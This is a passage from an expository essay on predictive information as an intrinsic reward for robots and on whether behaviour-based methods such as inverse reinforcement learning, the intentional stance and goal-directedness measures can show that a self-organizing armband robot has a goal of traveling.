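The change of sign reflects a different purpose. PI strengthens regular patterns of movement, whereas C-TeC sends the agent toward places it has already reached but could not have predicted from where it was. In their simplified analysis, Mohamed and colleagues also find no stable end point that the agent could easily reach, so its pattern of visits keeps changing.

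### Adding PI to a task reward

Zahedi, Martius and Ay tested whether PI helps a robot learn a task. To avoid the problem of rewarding single transitions, they calculated one-step PI from the recording of a whole episode and added it to the task reward at the end. Their learning method adds a random change to the controller's parameters in one trial, subtracts the same change in another, and shifts the parameters toward whichever did better. They also tested the entropy of the readings alone, to see whether the predictability term in PI was useful.

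They chose the first task because it conflicts with maximizing PI. A cart has to swing up a hinged pole and balance it, and it earns a reward only while the pole is within 5 degrees of upright. A balanced pole barely moves, so its angle has little entropy and therefore little PI. The researchers set the maximum PI reward to between 0 and 5 percent of the maximum task reward, and ran each setting 100 times.

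In the network they discuss in detail, every PI setting sped up learning over about the first 4,000 updates. Then the runs without PI began to catch up, and by about 5,000 updates only the smallest PI reward, 1.25 percent, still had an advantage. The differences were not statistically significant. Entropy alone did better, improving both learning speed and final performance at every setting.

Empowerment has the opposite effect on this apparatus. Klyubin and colleagues gave a controller no task and had it choose, at every step, the push that led to the highest empowerment over the following ten steps, and it balanced the pole. Near the upright position, different pushes lead to many different angles, whereas a pole that has tipped too far will fall whatever the cart does. The controller therefore keeps many angles reachable by holding the pole still, which gives low PI.

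The second task was ordinary walking. A simulated six-legged robot with 12 motors earned a reward for its distance from the start. The researchers had chosen a body, controller and reward that were known to work well together, and the robot learned within 250 updates. Calculating PI for all the joints at once would have taken too long, so they added up the PI of 20 randomly chosen pairs of joints. Neither PI nor entropy made a noticeable difference.

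In the third task, a six-legged robot had to climb out of a walled trap and received no reward until it was outside. Its controller was a generic one-layer network with 156 parameters, and its lower legs were 45 centimeters long. The table shows roughly how many updates the robot needed to get 5 meters beyond the trap, averaged over 30 runs.

| Height of the walls | No intrinsic reward | Intrinsic reward of 1 percent |
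|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 500 | 250 |
| 10 cm | 1,100 | 350 |
| 20 cm | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The intrinsic reward helped more on harder tasks. When the task reward is almost always zero, the learner can't tell which small random changes to the controller are better. An intrinsic reward favors varied movement until one of the movements gets the robot out. But PI and entropy did not differ significantly here either, and the robots with an intrinsic reward ended up performing the same as or worse than the others.

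Zahedi, Martius and Ay therefore advise against adding one-step PI to a task reward in general, at least with this type of learning, except on hard tasks with rare rewards when learning quickly matters more than the final result. In their experiments, PI also never did better than plain entropy. They suggest that in the cart experiment the pole's motion was already so regular that there were no further regularities to find with PI.

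The intrinsic reward lowered final performance because its weight stayed constant, so it kept pulling the robot away from the best solution after the robot had found it. The researchers had kept the weight constant because fading motivation does not suit open-ended learning, but after seeing their results, they recommended reducing it over time. They also proposed replacing random exploration with the gradient of PI. A similar idea was later used in DEP-RL, with a different self-organizing rule.

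Other ways of combining information with a task have worked better. Zahedi, Martius and Ay cite a 2006 experiment in which Prokopenko and colleagues evolved a snake-like robot. Including PI in the fitness score produced more robust movement than scoring distance alone. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) adds only a predictability term to the task reward. The agent gets more reward if a learned model can predict its action from its previous action and two successive states. This term alone would favor repeating one action forever, so the task reward is needed to make the agent move.

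### Learning what to represent

PI can also help an agent learn without being part of its reward. In *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL*, Lee, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained agents to control simulated bodies from camera images. Most of the information in an image doesn't help predict what happens next. Their method, PI-SAC, therefore trains the image-processing part of the network to keep the predictive information and discard the rest, while the task reward alone determines which actions the agent learns.

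Let X be the recent images together with the next few actions, and Y the images and rewards that follow. The network learns a summary Z of X that minimizes

β I(X; Z | Y) − I(Y; Z)

The first term removes information about the past that does not help predict the future, and β sets how strongly it does this. The second term favors a summary that helps predict the future.

On nine tasks, PI-SAC matched or improved on the best existing methods, usually with less practice. After 100,000 steps, its simulated cheetah scored 460 in running, compared with 344 for the next best method, but PI-SAC scored only 514 in walking, compared with a rival's 612. Moderate compression helped. Performance was best with β at 0.01, when the cheetah's summary contained about 6 nats of irrelevant information, compared with about 947 with β at zero.

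The summary can still leave out information needed for the task. When an arm had to reach a target, one version of the network recorded the target's position but left out the arm. The target stayed in one place during each episode, so its position alone was enough to match a past with its future. Randomly shifting the images by a few pixels fixed this.

PI-SAC trains a network to capture the PI in its data, whereas a robot driven by PI changes its behavior to produce more of it. In the room with the television, the PI-SAC network would learn to discard the random pictures, but this would give the agent no reason to leave. The success of PI-SAC is therefore not evidence that PI works as a motivation.

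### What recent comparisons test

Viteri and colleagues ask what an agent would learn if it maximized its intrinsic reward perfectly. They call one policy a better explorer than another if the first policy's records are enough to simulate what the second would have recorded, whichever possible world the agent is in, but not the reverse.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the machine's display off. Play keeps the display on and responding to button presses, partly at random, but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. The agent notices the alarm in either mode if it rings. Inspection is the better exploration because the agent already knows how the display works and could simulate it.

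Agents that maximize prediction error or empowerment always choose play. So do agents that maximize a bonus for rarely seen readings, if the bonus runs for long enough. Agents that maximize information gain choose inspection under any discounting. Viteri and colleagues also prove that when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent rules none out in advance, total information gain rises with every real improvement in exploration. In other small worlds, agents driven by maximum occupancy, state-visitation entropy or DIAYN pass up information they could have had.

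They do not analyze PI as an objective, but its value in the alarm world is easy to work out. After the start, the agent's readings alternate between the display and the alarm. In inspection mode both are zero at every step, apart from at most one ring, so long-run PI is zero. In play mode the agent can press the button that keeps the display above zero. The agent can then tell from each reading whether the next will come from the display or the alarm, which gives a PI of 1 bit. An agent that maximized long-run one-step PI would therefore choose play as well. It would still notice a ring, but while the alarm stayed silent, it could not be sure whether one was coming.

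Keller and colleagues had each agent explore with one of 24 intrinsic objectives, then measured how well the resulting world models supported tasks the agents had not practiced. The best combination overall was curiosity with a model that learns to reconstruct what the agent sees. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, the best agent reached 51 percent of the score of an agent trained on the task itself, and simple prediction error was among the strongest objectives. Many entropy and competency objectives did no better there than random exploration.

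A comparison with real animals favored a different objective. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated fruit fly with each of 20 objectives. The fly chose among seven ready-made actions, such as walking forward, turning and grooming. They then compared the simulated fly with recordings of nine real flies walking on a ball in the dark.

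In the real flies, activity in one brain region 8 to 15 seconds before a turn predicted its direction with 66.5 percent accuracy. The internal activity of the DIAYN agent predicted its turns with 82.1 percent accuracy. DIAYN was also the only objective whose behaviors varied in left-right preference about as much as individual flies do. Nine of the 20 objectives produced agents that never turned or turned only one way.

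The match is limited because the researchers supplied the seven actions and, for each agent, used whichever part of its network predicted turns best, whereas the fly's score came from a single brain region. The resemblance in behavior and activity also doesn't show that flies maximize anything like DIAYN's objective.

Neither team describes testing PI. The most similar objective in the fruit-fly study is C-TeC, which uses the ratio with the opposite sign. PI's supporters mainly claim that it finds the coordinated movements a particular body makes easy, and neither study measures this. The fruit-fly study could not have tested that claim, because its low-level controllers already coordinated the legs.

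## What behavior can and cannot show about goals

Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film and people who met the BB8 readily saw purposes in what moved in front of them. Whether a robot has the purpose people see in it is a separate matter. The armband that Martius and colleagues simulated makes a good test case, because it rolls, gets over an obstacle and turns back at walls under a rule that uses only joint readings. One can argue as follows that traveling is not its goal:

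1. The armband's behavior looks directed at an outcome, traveling.
2. Nothing in its controller, or in what shaped the controller, refers to traveling.
3. A system has an outcome as its goal only if something in the system, or in what shaped it, refers to that outcome.

The armband therefore looks directed at traveling without having travel as a goal, so looking directed is not enough for having a goal. One such robot would be enough to show this, but there are reasons to doubt each of the argument's premises.

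### Does the armband look directed?

Robot builders choose which recordings to publish and how to caption them. Der's dog often turned back from the barriers, and a viewer who saw mostly those moments might have said it was pacing. Describing the two humanoids as "wrestling" suggests that each has an opponent, but neither controller represents one.

The evidence for the armband is better, because Martius and colleagues measured its distance in ten runs at each update rate. But covering distance does not show that behavior is directed, since a log in a river does it too. Behavior looks directed mainly when the outcome keeps occurring despite disturbances. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett on patterns in human affairs that persist by "absorbing physical perturbations". The evidence of such persistence in the armband is one 40-second recording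 with two walls and an obstacle.

The premise still holds, because it is only about appearance and the recording does look purposeful, but the conclusion is more modest. A few good clips can show that a brief look misleads people. To show that long observation would also mislead them, researchers would have to report how often the armband turns back, gets stuck or stops rolling.

### Could predictive information be the goal?

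Martius and colleagues call the armband's behavior "goal-free exploration", but they also ask whether a robot can develop skills "driven by the sole objective to gain more and more information". These descriptions conflict if that objective counts as a goal, because the armband would then have one.

Traveling would still not be the armband's goal, because the definition of predictive information (PI) does not include distance. Traveling could be a means to PI, much as earning money is a means to other things, but a means is worth pursuing only where it works, and traveling is not always the best way to raise PI. The single wheeled robot that Zahedi and colleagues tested got its very high PI largely from switching between two speeds, and it explored slowly.

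There is also reason to doubt that the armband's rule pursues predictive information (PI) at all. The rule leaves out the noise term, so it would keep raising the loop's sensitivity even where the added noise made PI fall, which suggests that if it pursues anything, it pursues sensitivity.

A system's response to a disturbance is better evidence about whether it has a goal than its failure to settle, since people can pursue goals for years without reaching them. After a disturbance, a thermostat brings the room back to its set temperature, whereas the one-neuron system moves away from the state with the highest time-local predictive information (TiPI). This suggests that the system isn't seeking that state.

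Robots do not need an information goal to look purposeful, whatever one decides about the armband. Robots controlled by differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP) crawl and turn wheels, and Der and Martius found the DEP rule without starting from an objective.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The claim that a goal requires some reference to the outcome is the most controversial of the three. Dennett rejects the idea behind it, that having a goal depends on some further fact about what is inside the system. When we take the intentional stance toward a system, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires. When we take the physical stance, we predict its behavior from the laws of physics and its makeup. Dennett holds that if the intentional stance lets us predict a system's behavior reliably, the system has beliefs and desires in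 the full sense.

Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On the first, whether a person has a belief is an objective internal fact, like whether the person has a virus. On the second, it is like whether the person has style or talent, and the answer depends partly on one's interests. Dennett draws on both views, holding that the patterns in behavior are objective but can be found only by attributing beliefs and desires to predict what someone will do. *Real Patterns* compares beliefs to centers of gravity, which are real because they are good abstract objects. One can also define the center of the smallest sphere around all the socks Dennett has ever lost, but that abstract object is useless.

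The armband's desire to travel may be a useful abstraction, like a center of gravity, or a useless one, like the center of the smallest sphere containing every sock a person has lost. Assuming that the armband wants to travel gives fairly good predictions on an open floor, where one would expect it to keep rolling and to turn around at a wall.

Whether this is the best available prediction depends on the alternative. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. "It wants to reach the ground" does not explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, so physics does better. For a thermostat, the goal and the mechanism are about equally simple to state. For a program that plays the board game Go, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the network's weights. The armband's update rule fits on two lines, which favors the mechanism. But predicting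 the rolling from that rule requires simulating 18 joints in contact with the ground, so an observer without a computer would do better with the goal.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, the unity condition. Its example is an animal that gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. No single physiological mechanism covers just those cases, so saying "it wants food" connects facts that would otherwise have nothing in common. The armband does poorly on this test because its rolling and its turning back plausibly have the same cause, thresholds that keep moving against the commands. Attributing a goal to it would therefore connect nothing that the mechanism doesn't already connect.

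Biologists and philosophers of biology have another account of goals that does not require reference. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes goal-directedness as the tendency of a self-maintaining organization to preserve or recover the conditions it needs to continue. A bacterium can have a goal in this sense without representing it or having a designer. The armband still has no goal of traveling under this account, because it stays intact when it stops.

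So the requirement of reference is probably too strong as a general claim about goals, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even for Dennett, a few minutes of purposeful-looking movement are not enough to ascribe a goal, since the ascription has to keep predicting the system's behavior. *Grokking the intentional stance* points out that one can require successful predictions in situations nobody has yet observed, but that a model that generalizes so well needs further assumptions about how the system works inside.

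### Inferring a reward from behavior

Several formal methods are meant to replace the observer's impression with a calculation. Nobody has reported applying them to the armband, so we can only infer what results they would give.

The oldest is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, start from a policy π and characterize every reward R for which it is optimal, meaning that

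V_R(π) ≥ V_R(π′) for every other policy π′

where V_R is the expected return under that reward. There is always at least one solution. If R is zero everywhere, all policies earn the same, so every policy is optimal.

Other rewards can fit the behavior just as well. If we treat the armband as a point, it moves along a corridor at full speed and reverses at each end. This is optimal under a reward for speed, and also under a reward for keeping the joints moving, if they move only while the armband rolls. It is not optimal under a reward for being far from the starting point, because staying at the wall would yield more reward than turning back. We can therefore rule out distance as the goal, but we cannot tell whether the goal is speed or joint movement, the two that matter most here.

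A standard inverse reinforcement learning program could infer that the armband robot is rewarded for speed. It could never infer that the robot's objective is predictive information (PI), as its builders' paper states, because no fixed reward equals PI under every policy.

Observing an agent in more varied situations can rule out some of the goals that fit its earlier behavior. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioral experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the observer sees everything relevant and can design new environments, and the agent acts optimally in all of them. The armband only follows a local slope, so there is no reason to expect it to act optimally.

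Without optimality, the problem gets much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. An observer who knows the policy π completely still has to find a pair for which

p(R) = π

Any reward at all can satisfy this equation with some planner. Three pairs are especially simple:

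- The reward is zero, and the planner produces π whatever the reward is.
- The reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the most rewarding action at each step.
- The reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the least rewarding action at each step.

Preferring simple explanations does not help identify the goal, because these pairs of reward and planner are about as simple as any explanation of the policy π can be. Reversing the signs of both reward and planner also adds almost no complexity. The armband's movement can therefore be explained as competent pursuit of a goal of traveling or, almost as simply, as consistent failure at a goal of staying put.

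Armstrong and Mindermann study human preferences, and all of these answers are absurd for a human being. For the armband, though, the pair with zero reward is close to the truth, because its controller carries out the same update rule whatever value anyone places on traveling. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions that cannot come from the behavior. For a person, these are shared assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong, whereas an observer of the armband can read its program.

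Inferring a system's goals and beliefs together is no easier than inferring its goals alone. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) let an observer choose both a goal event and the environment the system is taken to believe it is in. Every system then has at least a trivial interpretation under which it acts optimally. Some interpretation makes a system's behavior the only optimal behavior if and only if the system is deterministic. The armband's controller is deterministic, so some combination of goal and belief fits its behavior and no other. Since this is true of any deterministic system, a perfect fit is not evidence of a goal.

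*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) adds the condition that a system's internal state must change as a rational agent's beliefs would, following Bayes' law. This test is harder to pass, but passing it shows only that an interpretation is consistent.

### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues do not ask which goal fits best. They compare the best explanation by goals with the best explanation without them. A "device" is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. An "agent" has a goal and takes a best action for it most of the time. Each class gives the observed behavior some probability, M_d for devices and M_g for agents. If both start out equally likely, then

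P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The test used a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four balloons, colored red, green, blue and magenta. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it. An agent could only have the goal of reaching one particular balloon. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each explanation assigns to the path, so lower values are better.

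| Path | Cost as device (nats) | Cost as agent (nats) | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles, 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Along walls, turning at each one | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Toward magenta, then to green | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| The same path, if agents may change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
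| Random, 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 nats makes an agent about 940 times as likely as a device. The verdict can depend heavily on which candidates the observer considers. The triangle changes direction halfway along its path, and its moves are the same in both rows, but the verdict reverses when the observer includes agents that switch goals.

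The armband looks most like the path along the walls. Orseau and colleagues say that the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" covers that path, though one may feel tempted to describe it as wanting to avoid walls. The armband would probably also be classified as a device if the list of devices included ones with slowly changing thresholds. Because its thresholds move, the armband can give different commands after the same reading, which would look erratic compared with the simple devices of the grid experiment. If the list included only those devices, the armband might be classified as an agent that likes traveling, because no device on the list would fit it well.

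### How well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a utility function U, they consider policies that favor an action more strongly the more utility it promises:

π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of a in s)

With β at zero the choice is random, and a large β makes it nearly optimal. MEG is the improvement in prediction over random guessing, at whichever β predicts best. For one decision among n options,

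MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)]

where the average is over what the system really does. In their example, a mouse sees cheese to the left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. Its MEG for getting cheese is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score ln 2, or 0.69, and one that chose at random would score zero.

The armband at a wall can serve as a similar example. Suppose that it either reverses or keeps pushing, that it reverses in nine collisions out of ten, and that it meets the left and right walls equally often. (The rate is invented, since Martius and colleagues give none.)

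| Utility | Better choice at left wall | Better choice at right wall | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveling | Reverse | Reverse | 0.37 |
| Keeping the joints moving | Reverse | Reverse | 0.37 |
| Being as far right as possible | Reverse | Push | 0 |
| Resting against a wall | Push | Push | 0.37 |

The last row follows from the definition, though it looks wrong, because MEG also counts a system that reliably does the opposite of what a utility recommends. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative sign. The tie between traveling and keeping the joints moving is a more serious problem. The two utilities recommend the same choice in every situation in the example, so no amount of data from these walls could distinguish between them.

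An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows the same dependence on candidates. In a grid with a cliff, they widened a goal region, which made it easier to reach. The MEG of the optimal policy for that goal fell, because reaching it was weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. But when they let a program search for the best-fitting utility, MEG stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares alone.

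The choice of variables matters just as much. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility may depend on the system's own actions. The armband would therefore score very high for issuing the commands it issues. They also prove that if actions affect a target only through intermediate variables, the system's score for those variables is at least as high as its score for the target. Any quantity computed from the armband's joint readings is such a target, so a robot that pursued it would score at least as high for the readings themselves. The theorem does not apply to the armband's position, which is not on the path from the actions through the readings to that quantity.

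Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. They also raise the problem of granularity, asking whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The armband's goal could likewise be to travel, to roll, to travel fast, or to leave wherever it is.

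Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's counterexamples are less damaging. In one, a mouse is in a grid without cheese, so every policy is equally good at getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that MEG is zero for a utility the system cannot affect, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge in a note. The granularity problem remains, and it makes any single score for "the" goal of the armband meaningless. But we can still compare two stated goals, which is all that the argument about traveling requires.

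*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures how fully an agent uses its abilities. A score of 1 means the agent does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Scoring the armband for traveling would require knowing how far its body could go under a good controller. The controllers that Rempis evolved could provide an estimate.

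### Would the controller change if traveling changed?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects. This definition does not depend on how well a goal fits the observed behavior. A rock of the right size to block a pipe perfectly fits the goal of stopping the water, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

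Their example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore succeeds with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, going right succeeds only 30 percent of the time. A mouse that learns about the change will start going left.

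Kenton and colleagues require two more tests to find out what the mouse cares about for its own sake. The mouse must still respond to changes in where the cheese is when getting cheese has no further effects, and it must stop responding when its moves no longer affect anything. Cheese passes both tests. The mouse's position fails the first, because the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the ice if its position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese.

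The corresponding test for the armband would use a conveyor belt that runs backward exactly as fast as the armband rolls forward, keeping it in place. At a steady speed, rolling on a belt involves the same forces as rolling on a floor, so the joint readings would be the same, the thresholds would change in the same way, and the armband would keep rolling. Traveling therefore has no influence on the controller, and by this definition it is not the armband's goal.

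The learning rule adapts to how the joints respond. In the one-neuron equations, if the motor moved its joint only half as far for the same command, the rule would raise C to about twice its usual value, restoring the strength of the feedback. If the armband has a goal in Kenton and colleagues' sense, the sensitivity of the loop is a much better candidate than traveling. Even this is uncertain, because they measure a policy after learning has converged, and the armband's controller never converges, so one would have to compare long-run averages of C and h.

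The belt alone would not distinguish the armband from one that evolved to roll. A network that Rempis evolved has no position sensor either, and its joint readings would be the same on the belt as on a floor, so it too would roll on the spot. The two differ in where their controllers came from. If Rempis had run the evolution on the belt with the same fitness score for traveling, networks that only kept pace with the belt would have scored nothing, and others would have survived. The TiPI rule would have produced the same rolling on the belt as on the floor.

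Kenton and colleagues distinguish a system on its own from the system together with the process that created it. In their account, a thermostat on its own is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone turned its heater into a cooler. The thermostat together with its creation process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. They treat a trained policy and its training in the same way. This supports considering what shaped a robot's controller when arguing about its goals, and watching the finished robot, however long, can miss that history.

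The claim that nothing that shaped the armband refers to traveling is safer for the rule than for the whole experiment. Nothing in the paper by Martius and colleagues suggests that they tuned the rule for distance, but they also shaped the armband by choosing the ring, the weak motors and the update rates. If it had stayed in one place, they might have changed the design or written about another robot.

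One must also choose what counts as the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that one can ascribe agency only relative to a frame, which includes a boundary between the system and its surroundings and a standard for which goals are meaningful. The armband has 18 neurons that exchange no signals, so one could count it as one system or as 18. If it is 18 systems, the other joints belong to each neuron's surroundings, and there is no single controller that could have traveling as its goal. The paper's argument is philosophical and includes no formal proof. Frame-dependence also does not make every answer equally good, since the belt experiment has the same outcome in every frame.

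### Experiments that would separate the goals

Watching the armband roll for longer would add little, because traveling and keeping the joints active go together on an ordinary floor. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well past behavior can predict behavior in new environments, even for systems that act on an internal model of the world. To distinguish the two goals, an experiment needs conditions in which they lead to different behavior. The predictions in the table are inferred from the rule, except where someone has run the test.

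| Intervention | A robot whose goal is traveling | A robot that only follows the TiPI rule | Done with the armband? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the route | Tries other ways until it travels again | Reverses, or changes to any movement that keeps its joints active | Yes, in one recording; it reversed |
| Carry it to another place | Goes on traveling, and returns only if it wants a particular place | Goes on moving, in a direction that depends on chance | Not reported |
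| Change the body | Finds a new way to travel, if it can learn | Moves in whatever way the new body makes easy, perhaps on the spot | Partly; it kept working under very different physical conditions |
| Cancel the travel with a belt | Changes its movement, if it can sense its position | Rolls on as before | Not reported |
| Hold the joint readings constant whenever it travels | Keeps traveling, if it can do so without those readings | Loses its rhythm and probably stops | Not reported |
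| Add noise to the readings whenever it travels | Keeps traveling, if it can cope with the noise | Has no direct reason to avoid traveling | Not reported |
| Freeze adaptation | Keeps traveling, if it has already learned how | Stops | Yes; it stopped |

Observers find blocking a robot's route the most convincing test of its goal, but this test is the least able to distinguish a robot that is trying to travel from one that is trying to keep its joints moving, because both turn back at a wall. A better test would offer the robot a choice, such as between a gap it could roll through and a corner where it could keep its joints moving without getting anywhere.

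Holding the sensor readings constant while the robot travels comes closest to a direct conflict, because traveling then lowers the variety of the sensor stream. Zahedi, Martius and Ay created this kind of conflict in a different machine by combining PI with a reward for balancing a pole. Their learner had an explicit task, however, so the experiment does not show what a task-free robot would do.

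Making travel noisy would help test whether the armband robot pursues predictive information (PI). A robot that maximized PI would travel less when traveling was noisy. If the armband kept rolling just as much, that would be evidence against PI as its goal, but not evidence that traveling is its goal.

Freezing the controller gave the most dramatic result, but this test doesn't show whether a robot has a goal of traveling. The six-legged robot, driven by the same kind of rule, kept moving with a frozen controller, even though it had no more of a traveling goal than the armband. A network evolved with a fitness score that rewarded traveling would also keep rolling, because its weights are already fixed.

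Some related tests exist for other robots. When someone stopped Stumpy's rotation in the wok, the rotation built up again, but this would also happen if Stumpy had a goal of rotating. Le Goff and colleagues tried homeokinetic control in thousands of different bodies, but without a travel-seeking controller for comparison. The missing tests for the armband would not require new hardware, because Martius and colleagues have published the simulation's source code, and adding a moving floor or a noisy joint sensor would be a small change.
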